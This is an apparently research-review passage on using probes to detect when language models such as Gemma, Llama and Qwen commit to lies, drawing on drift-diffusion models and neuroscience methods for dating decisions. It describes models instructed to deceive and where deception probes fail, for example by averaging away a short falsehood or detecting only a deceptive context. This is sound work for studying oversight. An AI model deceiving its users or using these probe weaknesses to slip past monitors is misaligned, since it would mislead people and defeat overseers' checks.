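Deception probes often use the tokens that sAwMIL discards. In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a design that trains probes on instruction pairs. Each pair contains the same true sentence twice, once after a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that asks for honesty and once after one that asks for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses this design with Gemma-2-9B. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person doing so. The researchers insert the sentence as the model's reply, so the model chooses none of the words.

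Natarajan and colleagues then drop the last five tokens so that the probe cannot learn from whether the stated fact is true. If each word and the full stop is one token, "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." becomes "The blue whale is the", which could still end with a true or a false claim. Both copies contain the same fact, so its truth alone could not separate them. But the true ending obeys the honest prompt and breaks the deceptive one, and a probe could learn to detect that mismatch if the ending stayed.

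Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect an intent to deceive, but the evidence is also consistent with the probes detecting only that the prompt has put the model in a deceptive role. They trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and selections of tokens. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the selection of tokens explained 0.6%, even though one selection used only the chat template's tokens, which contain no part of the sentence. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 0.3%. If the choice of tokens matters so little, the signal is probably present throughout the reply and does not build up towards the false word. Such a probe may show that a lie is likely, but it is poorly suited to showing when the model committed to it.

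Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on similar pairs with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two other datasets. In the first, the honest and deceptive examples contained the same answer, and only the situation described in the system prompt made it deceptive. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95. In the second, the situation was the same but the answers differed, and the best probe reached only 0.706. These probes were therefore much better at detecting a deceptive context than a deceptive answer. Model size may also matter, since Apollo's probe reached 0.964 on the second dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model.

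### From many scores to one

To classify a whole reply, a monitor has to turn its token scores into a single number. If *h*ₜ is the hidden state at token *t* and *w* is the probe's list of weights, the token's score is *s*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ. The most common choice is the average over all *T* tokens:

*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_T) / *T*

Other options are to take the last token's score, take the highest score, or train an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

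Averaging can hide a short falsehood in a long reply. Suppose a probe gives "working" a score of 8 in the 40-token hotel reply and gives every other token 0. The average is 0.2, the same as for a reply in which every token scores 0.2. A monitor would need the individual scores to find which word to check. The average would also be the same if the 8 came at token 3, so it can't show when the signal changed.

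Bajwa and Poesio found this kind of dilution in a test of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. The sycophantic and candid replies in their data share a template and usually differ only in the last word or so, as in "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany". The best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.879 on a new subject, mathematics, and the averaging probes came last. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's mistake. Averaging did better when the evidence was spread across the text, as in detecting conversations where a mistake could have serious consequences. On that task, the best averaging probe reached 0.774, and the last-token probes about 0.69.

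An average also depends on the kinds of token in a reply. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measures how certain models are of each token they write. Digits, punctuation and mathematical symbols have higher certainty on average than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a split word have higher certainty than the first. One reply can therefore have higher average certainty than another because it contains more numbers. Truth probes may have the same problem, though the paper did not test them.

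### Using a probe at another position

Reading a probe token by token assumes that a direction learned at one position means the same thing at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares ways of scoring a text with a direction fitted at its last token. Applying that direction to every token and keeping the highest score was worse in every case than scoring only the last token. Hidden states at intermediate tokens have a different average and spread from those at the last token, so the highest score can come from a token where the direction fits badly. The study did not fit a direction to all the tokens, so the worse result does not show that the intermediate tokens lack the information.

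A probe applied at the last token can also fail to transfer when the falsehood comes earlier in the text. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned true and false statements into short scripted conversations in which the assistant's last line was true or false. Probes trained on the bare statements worked well on these conversations, with both Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. When the researchers added unrelated small talk after that line, probes trained on either the statements or the short conversations transferred very poorly.

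They attribute this to the small talk weakening the last token's attention to the earlier falsehood. To counter this, they ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies, which greatly improved transfer from short conversations to long ones. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain came from giving every conversation the same ending.

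The rest may come from the phrase prompting the model to evaluate the conversation again. That is useful for finding a falsehood afterwards, but it does not recover the model's state when the falsehood appeared. The method also subtracts the average hidden state for each format and topic, which a monitor could not compute from a single conversation.

### What a rising or falling score can mean

Suppose the score of a falsehood probe jumps at "working" in the hotel reply. The model computed its probabilities for that word one token earlier, at "is", when "broken" might have been just as likely. A jump at the false word therefore shows when the probe detected the falsehood. The model may have committed to it well before then, or it may have sampled the word by chance with no earlier commitment.

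A rise in the signal before "working" cannot reflect the falsity of a claim the reply has not yet made. The rise might predict the falsehood, or it might reflect the reassuring tone of the words about heavy luggage. Researchers can test whether it predicts the falsehood by counting how many continuations from that point are false. Comparing two replies to the same prompt can't settle this, because their signals differ only once their texts do, and that difference in the text may have nothing to do with the lift.

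A drop in the score after the false word is just as ambiguous. If the reply goes on to wish the guest a pleasant stay, the score may drop because the new tokens have little to do with the lift, even though the model would still give the same false answer if the guest asked again.

The sign of a probe's score may change its meaning over a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Their training data included prompts announcing an "opposite day", on which the model should give wrong answers, so that the probe would not just learn which answer the prompt called for. They then fed the model a scripted conversation about its own consciousness and tested the probe after each turn. The probe stayed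 broadly reliable on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. On questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, its scores reversed, and it rated as non-factual the answer it had rated as factual at the start. The scores also reversed in a conversation that Gemma generated itself.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be adopting a role that the conversation cues. Whatever the cause, a score that crosses zero between turns could mean that the model now gives a different answer, or that it represents the same answer differently. Such a shift has less time to occur within a single sentence, but a probe trained at the full stop may still fit poorly ten tokens earlier. One way to tell a changing signal from a poorly fitting probe is to train a probe at each position and test it at all the others, as neuroscientists do with recordings of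 brain activity.

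## How do neuroscientists date a decision, and does the method carry over?

In a classic experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots and moves its eyes to show whether they are mostly drifting left or right. The eye movement is easy to time, but the monkey may have decided earlier without any visible sign, so neuroscientists look for the decision in recordings from many neurons. Like a language model's grid of hidden states, these recordings contain a long list of numbers for each moment. In both cases, researchers have to distinguish a decision from a signal that only predicts one.

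Many neuroscientists start from a sequential-sampling model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a bound. The model defines commitment exactly, as the point when the evidence reaches the bound, after which further evidence cannot reverse the choice.

### The drift-diffusion model

The best-known sequential-sampling model covers choices between two options. It keeps a running total *x* of the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other, which Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares to a tug-of-war. In each short interval d*t*, the total changes by

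d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*.

The drift *v* is the average evidence gained per unit of time. d*W* is a random nudge with mean 0 and variance d*t*, and *s* sets its strength. The decision ends when *x* reaches +*a* or −*a*. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) uses the same equation and bounds, and lets *x* start anywhere between them.

If *x* starts at 0 and the drift is positive, +*a* is the correct bound. The chance of reaching it, and the mean time to reach either bound, are

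*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²)) and *T* = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²).

Both formulas follow from averages that the noise cannot shift. The quantity exp(−2*vx*/*s*²) stays the same on average as the total moves, and it starts at 1, so its average at the bounds must also be 1:

*P* exp(−2*va*/*s*²) + (1 − *P*) exp(2*va*/*s*²) = 1.

Solving this for *P* gives the first formula. The nudges cancel out on average, so the mean final position, *a*(2*P* − 1), equals the drift *v* multiplied by the mean time. Dividing by *v* gives the second formula.

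Suppose *x* tracks which answer the hotel assistant is leaning toward as it writes about the lift, with +*a* for the true answer and −*a* for the false one. Let the drift *v* be 0.1 per token, *s*² be 0.2 and *a* be 2. Then 2*va*/*s*² is 2, so the assistant reaches the true answer in 88.1% of replies and the false one in 11.9%. The mean time to reach either answer is 20 × tanh(1), or about 15.2 tokens. The table shows the effect of changing one setting.

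| Setting | Replies that reach the true answer | Mean time to a bound |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 88.1% | 15.2 tokens |
| Bounds at ±3 | 95.3% | 27.2 tokens |
| Drift of 0.05 | 73.1% | 18.5 tokens |
| *s*² of 0.4 | 73.1% | 9.2 tokens |
| Start at +1 | 96.8% | 8.7 tokens |
| Start at −1 | 64.4% | 15.8 tokens |

Wider bounds make decisions slower and more accurate. Krajbich notes that, under reasonable assumptions, no other procedure reaches a given accuracy in less time on average.

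The simplest version of the model also predicts that correct and wrong choices take equally long, which is rarely true of people. In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff fixed this by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. When the drift is weak, choices are slower and more often wrong, so wrong choices take longer on average.

### What the settings would mean for a probe

A researcher could apply the model to a reply by treating a probe's score at each token as *x*, with the score at the end of the prompt as the starting point. An instruction to lie might place the starting point at or beyond the false bound, leaving nothing to decide during the reply. An incentive to lie could either move the starting point towards the lie or weaken the drift towards the truth at every token. A shifted starting point makes lies arrive sooner than true answers, which a weaker drift alone does not do.

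The bound would be a score beyond which the answer no longer changes. To establish one, the researcher has to show that later evidence has no effect, as well as that the score is high. Psychologists add a "non-decision time" for the parts of a response that don't involve weighing options, such as moving a hand. In the hotel reply, non-decision time might cover "Thank you for asking" and any words between the bound and "working".

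The parameters *v*, *s* and *a* have no natural unit. Multiplying all three by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so researchers have to fix one of them, usually the noise *s*. Doubling all of a probe's weights likewise doubles its scores, so a drift of 0.1 from one probe cannot be compared with a drift of 0.1 from another.

If a probe's forecasts of the final answer are well calibrated, they do not drift on average. For example, if the probe correctly gives a 30% chance of a lie at token 10, its forecasts at token 20 must also average 30% across all continuations from that point. But when researchers plot only the replies that ended in a lie, they select the ones in which the forecast eventually rose. The average forecast in that group is guaranteed to rise, whether or not the model was gathering evidence.

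### Decoding a decision variable

A decision variable is a running quantity whose sign shows which choice is currently favoured and whose size shows how strongly. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) decoded one from an artificial network trained on the dots task. The network received video frames and was rewarded for correctly answering "left" or "right". One of its layers was recurrent, meaning it carried information from one frame to the next.

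After training, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the network's eventual choice from this layer's activity at each moment. If the regression's output changed sign before the response, they counted it as a change of mind. These changes were more common when the motion was hard to see, and they more often went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Earlier studies had found both patterns in monkeys.

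With a language model, a researcher would generate many replies to one prompt, label each by its final answer, and train a similar classifier on the hidden states at each token. The classifier's output on new replies would be the decision variable. In the invented hotel reply, the favoured answer goes from true to false, back to true and then to false again, so a perfect classifier's output would change sign three times. A real classifier's output would also sometimes change sign by chance when it is close to zero, which is why Wispinski and colleagues required the variable to pass a threshold.

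In the dots task, a change of mind is usually a correction because the video keeps supplying new information. The hotel assistant has all its facts before the reply begins, so if its decision variable crosses zero at token 14, the cause must be either the words it has written so far or further processing of the same facts.

### Aligning the trials

Before averaging trials, researchers must choose a point at which to align them. Aligning them to the start of the stimulus shows how quickly the signal builds up. In Wispinski and colleagues' network, as in monkeys, the activity of many units rose faster when the motion was clearer. Aligning trials to the response shows whether the signal reaches a common level just before the animal acts, as it would if there were a bound. Some of the network's units did reach such a level, though the level appeared to be lower when the network took longer to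 respond.

For a language model, the corresponding reference points are the end of the prompt and the answer onset. If the word "working" appears at token 12 in one hotel reply and at token 33 in another, an average at token 20 mixes a reply that has already given its answer with one that is still in its opening about luggage. Aligning replies to the answer onset avoids this. However, a common level just before the onset may reflect only the next word, a confusion Han and colleagues warn about. The case for a bound would be stronger if the common level appeared several tokens earlier, at a time that varied between replies.

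Using both alignments can guard against this. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), for example, trains detectors on windows counted back from an agent's decision and applies them to stretches counted forward from the start of its task.

### Testing a probe at other times

Temporal generalisation means training a decoder at one moment and testing it at every other moment. The results form a square table, with training times along one side and test times along the other. *From Thought to Action* (2025), a study of brain activity during language production, explains how to read it. If a feature has a stable code, a decoder trained at any moment works at all the others, and high scores fill a square. If the code keeps changing, each decoder works only near the moment it was trained on, and high scores lie along the diagonal.

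The study found a diagonal for letters and, as predicted, wider diagonals for larger units of language. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) applied the same analysis to speech, training decoders at times from 7.5 seconds before a sound or word to 5 seconds after it. The codes for phonemes, syllables and words all changed over time. The authors suggest that this keeps successive units from interfering with each other.

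The same table would help interpret a probe trajectory. Suppose probes trained at tokens 10, 20 and 30 each have an AUROC of 0.85 at their own position. If the probe from token 30 also scores 0.85 at token 10, the signal is stable. If it scores 0.5 there, the information was available at token 10 along another direction. In that case, a researcher who used only the probe from token 30 would see the signal rise late in the reply and might mistake the rise for a commitment.

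*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* applied a last-token direction to earlier tokens, but comparisons like this test only one training position. No one seems to have published a full table of training and test positions for truth probes on generated replies. Building one would require aligning the replies first, since token 20 can be part of a greeting in one reply and part of the answer in another.

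### Dating the commitment in each trial

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, estimated when rats committed to a decision on individual trials. Each rat kept its nose in a central port while clicks played at random times from its left and right for between 0.2 and 1 second. It then received water if it turned to the side with more clicks. Because the rat had to wait until the clicks ended, it could make up its mind well before it moved.

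The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and the striatum. They first used a deep-learning method to find out how the activity changed over time, without assuming a bound. The activity went through two phases, moving mainly in response to the clicks at first, then mainly under its own dynamics and in a largely different direction.

Luo and colleagues then built a simpler model around this change. Its decision variable *z* follows the drift-diffusion rule until it reaches a bound *B*:

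*z*(*t* + 1) = *z*(*t*) + clicks + noise while −*B* < *z* < *B*, and afterwards *z* stays at the bound.

One weight links each neuron's firing to *z* before *z* reaches a bound, and another links them afterwards. All the neurons switch weights at the same time, which makes the moment easier to detect. The researchers dated a commitment to when the model's probability that *z* was at a bound exceeded 0.8.

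Luo and colleagues could date the commitment in about 35% of trials. The times varied widely and were not tied to the start of the clicks, their end or the rat's movement, which sometimes came a second or more later. To test whether these were real commitments, they aligned the trials by the estimated time and measured how much clicks at each moment affected the rat's choice. The effect dropped abruptly to zero after the estimated commitment. This test used the 9,397 of 55,057 trials in which the estimated time was at least 0.2 seconds from both the start and the end of the clicks.

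As the model predicts, commitments were also easier to detect when one side had many more clicks, and rats made more mistakes in trials without a detected commitment. However, the test with the clicks is not fully independent of the estimate, because the model dated each commitment using the clicks and the rat's choice as well as the neural activity. Because it uses the final choice, the published method works only in hindsight, and a monitor would have to do without that information.

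To repeat the experiment with a language model, researchers would need a counterpart to the clicks. They could insert short pieces of evidence, such as a reminder of the maintenance notice, at random points in a reply and estimate the commitment time from hidden states in the same run. If the estimate is right, only reminders inserted before that time should affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues did something close to this when they placed altered numbers in a model's reasoning, but they dated the commitment from the model's confidence in an answer and did not fit a separate model to its hidden states.

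The change of direction in the rats' neural activity also suggests a risk in relying on a single probe. A probe fitted to the early phase might lose the signal just as the decision becomes final, and a researcher could mistake the resulting drop in its score for doubt.

### Ramps that may be jumps

An average can rise gradually even if no single trial does. Imagine ten hotel replies in which a probe's score for the false answer jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step. The jump comes at token 3 in one reply, token 6 in the next, and so on up to token 30.

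| Token | Replies that have jumped | Average score | Scores in individual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | nine at 0, one at 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.3 | seven at 0, three at 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.5 | five at 0, five at 1 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.8 | two at 0, eight at 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.0 | ten at 1 |

The average score rises steadily, although no single reply ever has a score of 0.5. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the model commits to the lie gradually. Aligning the replies at the point where each one's score jumps would show that the change is abrupt.

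Luo and colleagues had this problem in their own data. When they aligned trials to the start of the sounds, the influence of the clicks changed smoothly over time, but when they aligned trials to the estimated time of commitment, it dropped suddenly. The average path of neural activity also curved smoothly, and their model reproduced that curve by averaging paths that turned sharply at different times.

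Aligning data to an estimated jump can create the opposite illusion. If a researcher picks the largest rise in each noisy trajectory and averages around it, even pure noise will show a step. For a fair test, the researcher has to choose the jump using one part of the data and look for it in another. Shuffling the estimated times between trials also gives a useful baseline.

Whether a signal ramps or jumps can depend on which neurons the researcher examines. In Luo and colleagues' model, the same decision produces three patterns across neurons. A neuron with equal weights before and after the bound ramps up until the bound. One with a larger weight afterwards looks more like a step, and one with a larger weight beforehand ramps up and then declines. Two truth probes that read different directions could likewise give different results on whether a lie formed gradually, and both could be accurate.

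Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, reached a similar conclusion in monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard contained more red or green squares. Neurons differed widely in how their average activity changed over time, but a single decision variable, to which each neuron responded in its own way, could explain most of this variety. Their model also fitted the activity on individual trials better than the averages did.

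In that model, the decision variable moves through a landscape with a slope leading to the correct choice and a barrier in front of the wrong one. An error occurs only when noise pushes the variable over the barrier. If lies worked like this, a language model might stay close to the truth for most of a reply and then move quickly towards the false answer after one unlikely word. If the language model had a strong incentive to give the false answer, the slope might instead lead to that answer.

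### Does the evidence add up?

A drift-diffusion model can fit the choices and their timing even if the decision-maker isn't adding up evidence. In extrema detection, for example, the decision-maker looks at each piece of evidence separately, without keeping a running total, and answers as soon as one piece is extreme enough.

The worked example shows how similar extrema detection and drift-diffusion can look. Suppose the evidence at each token has the same variance as before, 0.2, but a mean of 0.19, and the decision-maker answers when a single piece of evidence is above 0.89 or below −0.89. Each token then has a 5.9% chance of producing a true answer and a 0.8% chance of producing a false one. About 88% of answers are true, and they take 15 tokens on average, almost the same as in the drift-diffusion example. Researchers estimate the mean evidence by fitting the model, so the difference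 between means of 0.1 and 0.19 would not tell them which process produced the data. The spread of decision times is more informative, because extrema detection often stops within the first few tokens, while a running total needs time to reach its bound. Allowing for non-decision time can hide part of that difference.

Wispinski and colleagues, who cite a 2020 study by Stine and colleagues on this point, therefore examined more than speed and accuracy. They calculated that using a single time step of motion could give at most 80.3% accuracy on their task, and their networks exceeded that limit. Activity in many units of the recurrent layer also built up in proportion to the strength of the motion. Networks without recurrence could do the task, but they appeared to respond to single extreme moments.

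Averaged neural activity has the same weakness as behaviour. A ramp in the average may come from accumulation or from jumps at different times on different trials, so, as Genkin and colleagues point out, the average does not uniquely determine what happens on single trials. Wispinski and colleagues consider accumulation much better supported than extrema detection in primates, but the evidence comes from animals and does not transfer to language models.

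Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested directly whether language models add up evidence. They showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the standard condition there were 40 letters, with a difference of about 4 between the two counts. The researchers then used a regression to measure how much a letter at each position influenced the final preference:

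preference = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀*x*₄₀ + error,

where *x*ᵢ is +1 if letter *i* is one target and −1 if it is the other. A model that counts properly gives every position the same weight.

When the models had to answer immediately, they relied heavily on the last few letters and gave little weight to most of the others. Their answers were often no better than guesses. When they could reason in writing first, they weighted the letters nearly equally. In the examples Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back over the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and used them to answer. The running total seems to have been in the text, so the models had to write it down before they could use it.

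This makes it risky to assume that hidden states accumulate evidence about a lie from token to token. The task involved counting letters, though, and a model may handle reasons for and against honesty differently. The regression also describes only how evidence affects the answer and does not identify an internal counter. Still, if a model does not keep a simple tally across turns, a smoothly rising probe score is not enough on its own to show accumulation.

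### Where the analogy breaks down

The drift-diffusion model treats time as continuous, but a language model generates a reply one token at a time. A total that moves in separate steps usually overshoots its bound, and a standard correction for this changes the worked example's 88.1% and 15.2 tokens to about 91% and 18 tokens. Tokens also differ from each other far more than milliseconds do. A comma may add almost no evidence, while the word "unfortunately" may nearly settle the answer. The drift per token therefore depends partly on how wordy the reply is.

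In the laboratory, the clicks do not depend on what the rat is thinking. A language model reads its own output as new input, so a word that leans towards the lie can make the next one lean further. A modified equation can describe this feedback:

d*x* = (*v* + *λx*) d*t* + *s* d*W*.

With a drift of 0.1 and *λ* also at 0.1, the average push is towards the truth when *x* is above −1 and towards the lie when it is below. The reply then has a tipping point at −1 but no bound, and a run that passes −1 can still return by chance. Fitting an ordinary drift-diffusion model to such replies could produce an estimate of a bound that does not exist.

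The noise also has a different source. Neurons are noisy, so an animal's responses to the same stimulus can diverge at any moment during a trial. Apart from rounding, two runs of a language model on the same prompt diverge only through sampling. Under greedy decoding, the probe's score may still rise and fall along the text, but these movements repeat in every run, so they are not noise in the equation's sense.

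For this reason, apparent changes of mind need to be interpreted with particular care. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, answers to repeated questions were separate draws from a state that held no choice, though the changes between them looked like a drifting belief.

Researchers who study language models can also resample from any point in a reply, as Merrill and Srivastava do to locate commitment junctures. Neuroscientists can't replay a moment in an animal's decision, so they have to estimate the probability of each choice with a fitted model.

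Finally, a language model can keep writing after it reaches a bound. In the standard dots task, the animal responds as soon as it has decided, so the time of the response sets a latest possible time for the decision. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) finds that reasoning models write another 760 tokens on average after the last change in their predicted answer. The length of a reply is therefore a poor guide to when the decision ended. Luo and colleagues' rats are a better comparison because they also had to wait after deciding.

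A reply can also reach its answer before the evidence reaches a bound. In the continuous version of the worked example, about 9% of replies would still be between the bounds at token 32, and the assistant would have to write "working" or "broken" next anyway. In Luo and colleagues' model, the choice in such cases depends on which side *z* is on at the end of the trial. A false answer that arises in this way has no commitment time before the answer, so a method that assigns one to every lie would be wrong here.

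### The nearest applications to language models

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted equations with drift and noise to the hidden states of eight language models. They recorded the top layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence of reasoning, which gave about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. They reduced each state to 40 numbers, which kept about half of the variation. Their fitted model switches between several regimes, each with its own drift and noise. With four regimes, it explained about 68% of the variation in the next state on new data, compared with 51% for a single linear equation.

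The paper also applies the method to changes of belief. It exposes Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B to misinformation during a chain of reasoning and, after each sentence, measures how strongly the model endorses the false claim. Most runs either stayed close to rejecting the claim or moved sharply towards accepting it. A version of the method with three regimes predicted whether a run would end near rejection or acceptance with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. Its advantage over simpler methods is hard to judge, because the paper's text lists their accuracies as 62% to 78% and its table lists them as 52% to 68%.

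This is the closest published work to a drift-diffusion account of how a model comes to state a falsehood, but it differs from a study of lying in several ways. The misinformation came from outside the model, and a model that accepts it is making an honest mistake. The equations also have no bound that ends the decision, so a run can in principle leave the regime of accepting the false claim, even if it is strongly drawn to stay there. Carson and Reisizadeh also removed small steps between sentences from their main dataset, which could make gradual changes look more like jumps.

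In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) analyzed choices first and then hidden states. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then must name the biased one. The researchers fitted a model of evidence accumulation to the choices of people and many language models. One of its parameters, *β*, describes memory. When *β* is 0, all evidence keeps its full weight. Positive values mean older evidence fades, and negative values mean early evidence dominates.

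Extended reasoning generally moved *β* closer to 0 and made the final choice follow the evidence more closely. Guiomar and colleagues then compared the fitted model with hidden states from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In one example game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to button A around round 11. With high reasoning effort, the hidden states moved away from the region associated with C at round 12 and settled near A from round 14. With low effort, they stayed near C throughout, as the fitted model predicted.

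The comparison links an accumulation model to hidden states round by round, and a study of lies would need to do the same token by token. But the comparison covers only one game, and the researchers did not intervene on the hidden states. Probes trained at one level of reasoning effort failed almost completely at the other, so trajectories from different settings may not be comparable. The accumulation model also needs no bound, because the rules of the game set when the player has to answer.

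No published study appears to have fitted a full sequential-sampling model, with a drift, noise, a starting point and bounds, to truth-probe readings taken as a language model generates a lie. Such a study would need prompts that can lead to either a truthful reply or a lie, and enough replies to each prompt to compare the two. It would also have to show that the sequential-sampling model predicts new replies better than a model with sudden jumps and no accumulation, and that evidence inserted after the readings reach the estimated bound no longer changes the answer.

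## When does the model's preferred answer stop changing?

Researchers can compute a language model's preference at any token, whereas neuroscientists have to infer an animal's preference from recordings of its neurons. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its text, so researchers can list the answers a reply could give and compare their probabilities before the model has written any of them.

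### Scoring the answers before they appear

Zhang and colleagues start with two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and list one or more complete wordings of each. The score of a wording *y* is the log of the probability that the model would write all of it next:

*S*(*y*) = log *p*(*y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₂) + … + log *p*(*y*_T),

where each probability takes into account the text so far and the earlier tokens of the wording. To score an answer, they add up the probabilities of its wordings and take the log of the total. The log-odds are the difference between the two answers' scores:

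*δ* = *S*(yes) − *S*(no).

A positive *δ* means the model favours "yes". The share of the probability that goes to "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−*δ*)), so a *δ* of 2 gives it 88%.

Suppose a guest asks whether the lift is working, and the hotel assistant gives a shorter reply than before: "We want every stay to be easy. The lift is working." Here "yes" is the false answer. After the first sentence, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, then "lift" 0.2, "is" 0.8 and "working" 0.25, so the whole wording has a probability of 0.02. Suppose another false wording, "The lift is running", has a probability of 0.01, and the honest wordings, such as "The lift is broken", have a total probability of 0.003. Then *δ* is log(0.03/0.003), or 2.3. The table gives invented values for the whole reply up to the answer.

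| Token | Text at that token | Log-odds of the false answer | Its share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We | −1.2 | 23% |
| 2 | want | −1.8 | 14% |
| 3 | every | −2.5 | 8% |
| 4 | stay | +2.6 | 93% |
| 5 | to | −0.4 | 40% |
| 6 | be | +1.1 | 75% |
| 7 | easy | +1.6 | 83% |
| 8 | . | +2.3 | 91% |
| 9 | The | +1.7 | 85% |
| 10 | lift | +3.8 | 98% |
| 11 | is | +6.0 | 99.8% |

The answer onset is token 12, "working". The false answer stays ahead from token 6 but doesn't reach Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 2 until token 8. The commitment time is therefore token 8, and the lead is 4 tokens. Token 4 does not count because the honest answer moves ahead again at token 5. The dip at token 9 doesn't change the commitment time because the false answer is still ahead. With a threshold of 3, the commitment time would be token 10 and the lead would be 2 tokens.

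The result depends on which wordings the researchers list. When Zhang and colleagues scored labels alone instead of complete final lines, the favoured answer stayed the same in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. Such a list would be harder to write for lies, because a model can also mislead with evasions and half-truths that fit neither answer.

### How early Qwen3-4B settles

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 352 replies from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Most of the tasks asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, and the rest asked whether one sum was larger than another. The model filled in a five-line template, with its working first and its answer on the last line. The researchers later repeated the experiment with tighter control over the format of the replies.

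| Task | Mean answer onset | Mean lead | Mean lead in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | token 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | token 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, answers "affirmative" and "negative" | token 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two sums | token 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The model's preference settled before the verdict in nearly every reply, but the size of that lead in tokens is much less certain. In the even-or-odd tasks, the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, so a minority of long leads raised the mean. Because the lead was shorter when the experiment was repeated, Zhang and colleagues warned against treating any number of tokens as a general property of the model.

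The template also makes the leads look longer than they are. Its fourth line states whether the total is even or odd, but the researchers' software doesn't register an answer until the "yes" or "no" on the fifth, several tokens later. A lead of 3.5 tokens is roughly the distance from "even" to "yes", so if the repeat kept that line, the preference may have settled only once the model had effectively stated the answer.

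Qwen made mistakes only when comparing sums, where it was right 84% of the time. In eight of its ten wrong replies, its preference settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before onset. In the 54 correct replies, it settled an average of 32.9 tokens before onset. The preferred answer also changed more often in the eight wrong replies, an average of 5.5 times compared with 0.7 in the correct ones.

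The log-odds therefore follow the answer the model is going to give, whether or not it is true. They cannot detect lies on their own, since a settled preference for a falsehood looks the same as one for a fact. Eight replies are too few to show that wrong answers generally settle later, and Qwen had no reason to lie in any of them.

### Why continuing greedily proves nothing

Under greedy decoding, simply stopping the model partway through a reply and letting it continue can't show when its preferred answer stopped changing, because it will reach the same answer wherever it is restarted, apart from rounding effects. If a researcher restarts the reply after token 10, the text so far is the same as in the original run, so the most probable next token is the original token 11. Once that token is added, the text still matches the original, so the most probable next token is the original token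 12, and so on to the end.

If the hotel reply came from greedy decoding, a restart at token 3 would still end in "working", even though the honest answer has 92% of the probability at that point. The log-odds avoid this problem because they also include the probability of the answer that the model never writes.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) resamples from partial reasoning to measure how often the model reaches its original answer again. By this measure, correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, so a wrong answer can become the likely outcome very early.

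### Forcing an early answer

Reasoning models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and in the middle of one the model is rarely about to state a final answer. Researchers therefore cut the trace, add a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "The final answer is", and read what the model writes next. This technique, called forced answering, avoids the greedy tautology because the added words change the text. It dates to at least 2023, when Lanham and colleagues found that cutting a trace short often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) recounts.

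*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from a partial trace: forced answering, an attention probe, and a text monitor, which is a separate language model that reads the trace and judges which answer, if any, it is heading towards. The paper tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science.

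On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start of the trace, while the text monitor matched it only later. On the science questions, all three methods matched the final answer much less often at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap between question types was smaller, with 0.435 on recall questions and 0.227 on science questions.

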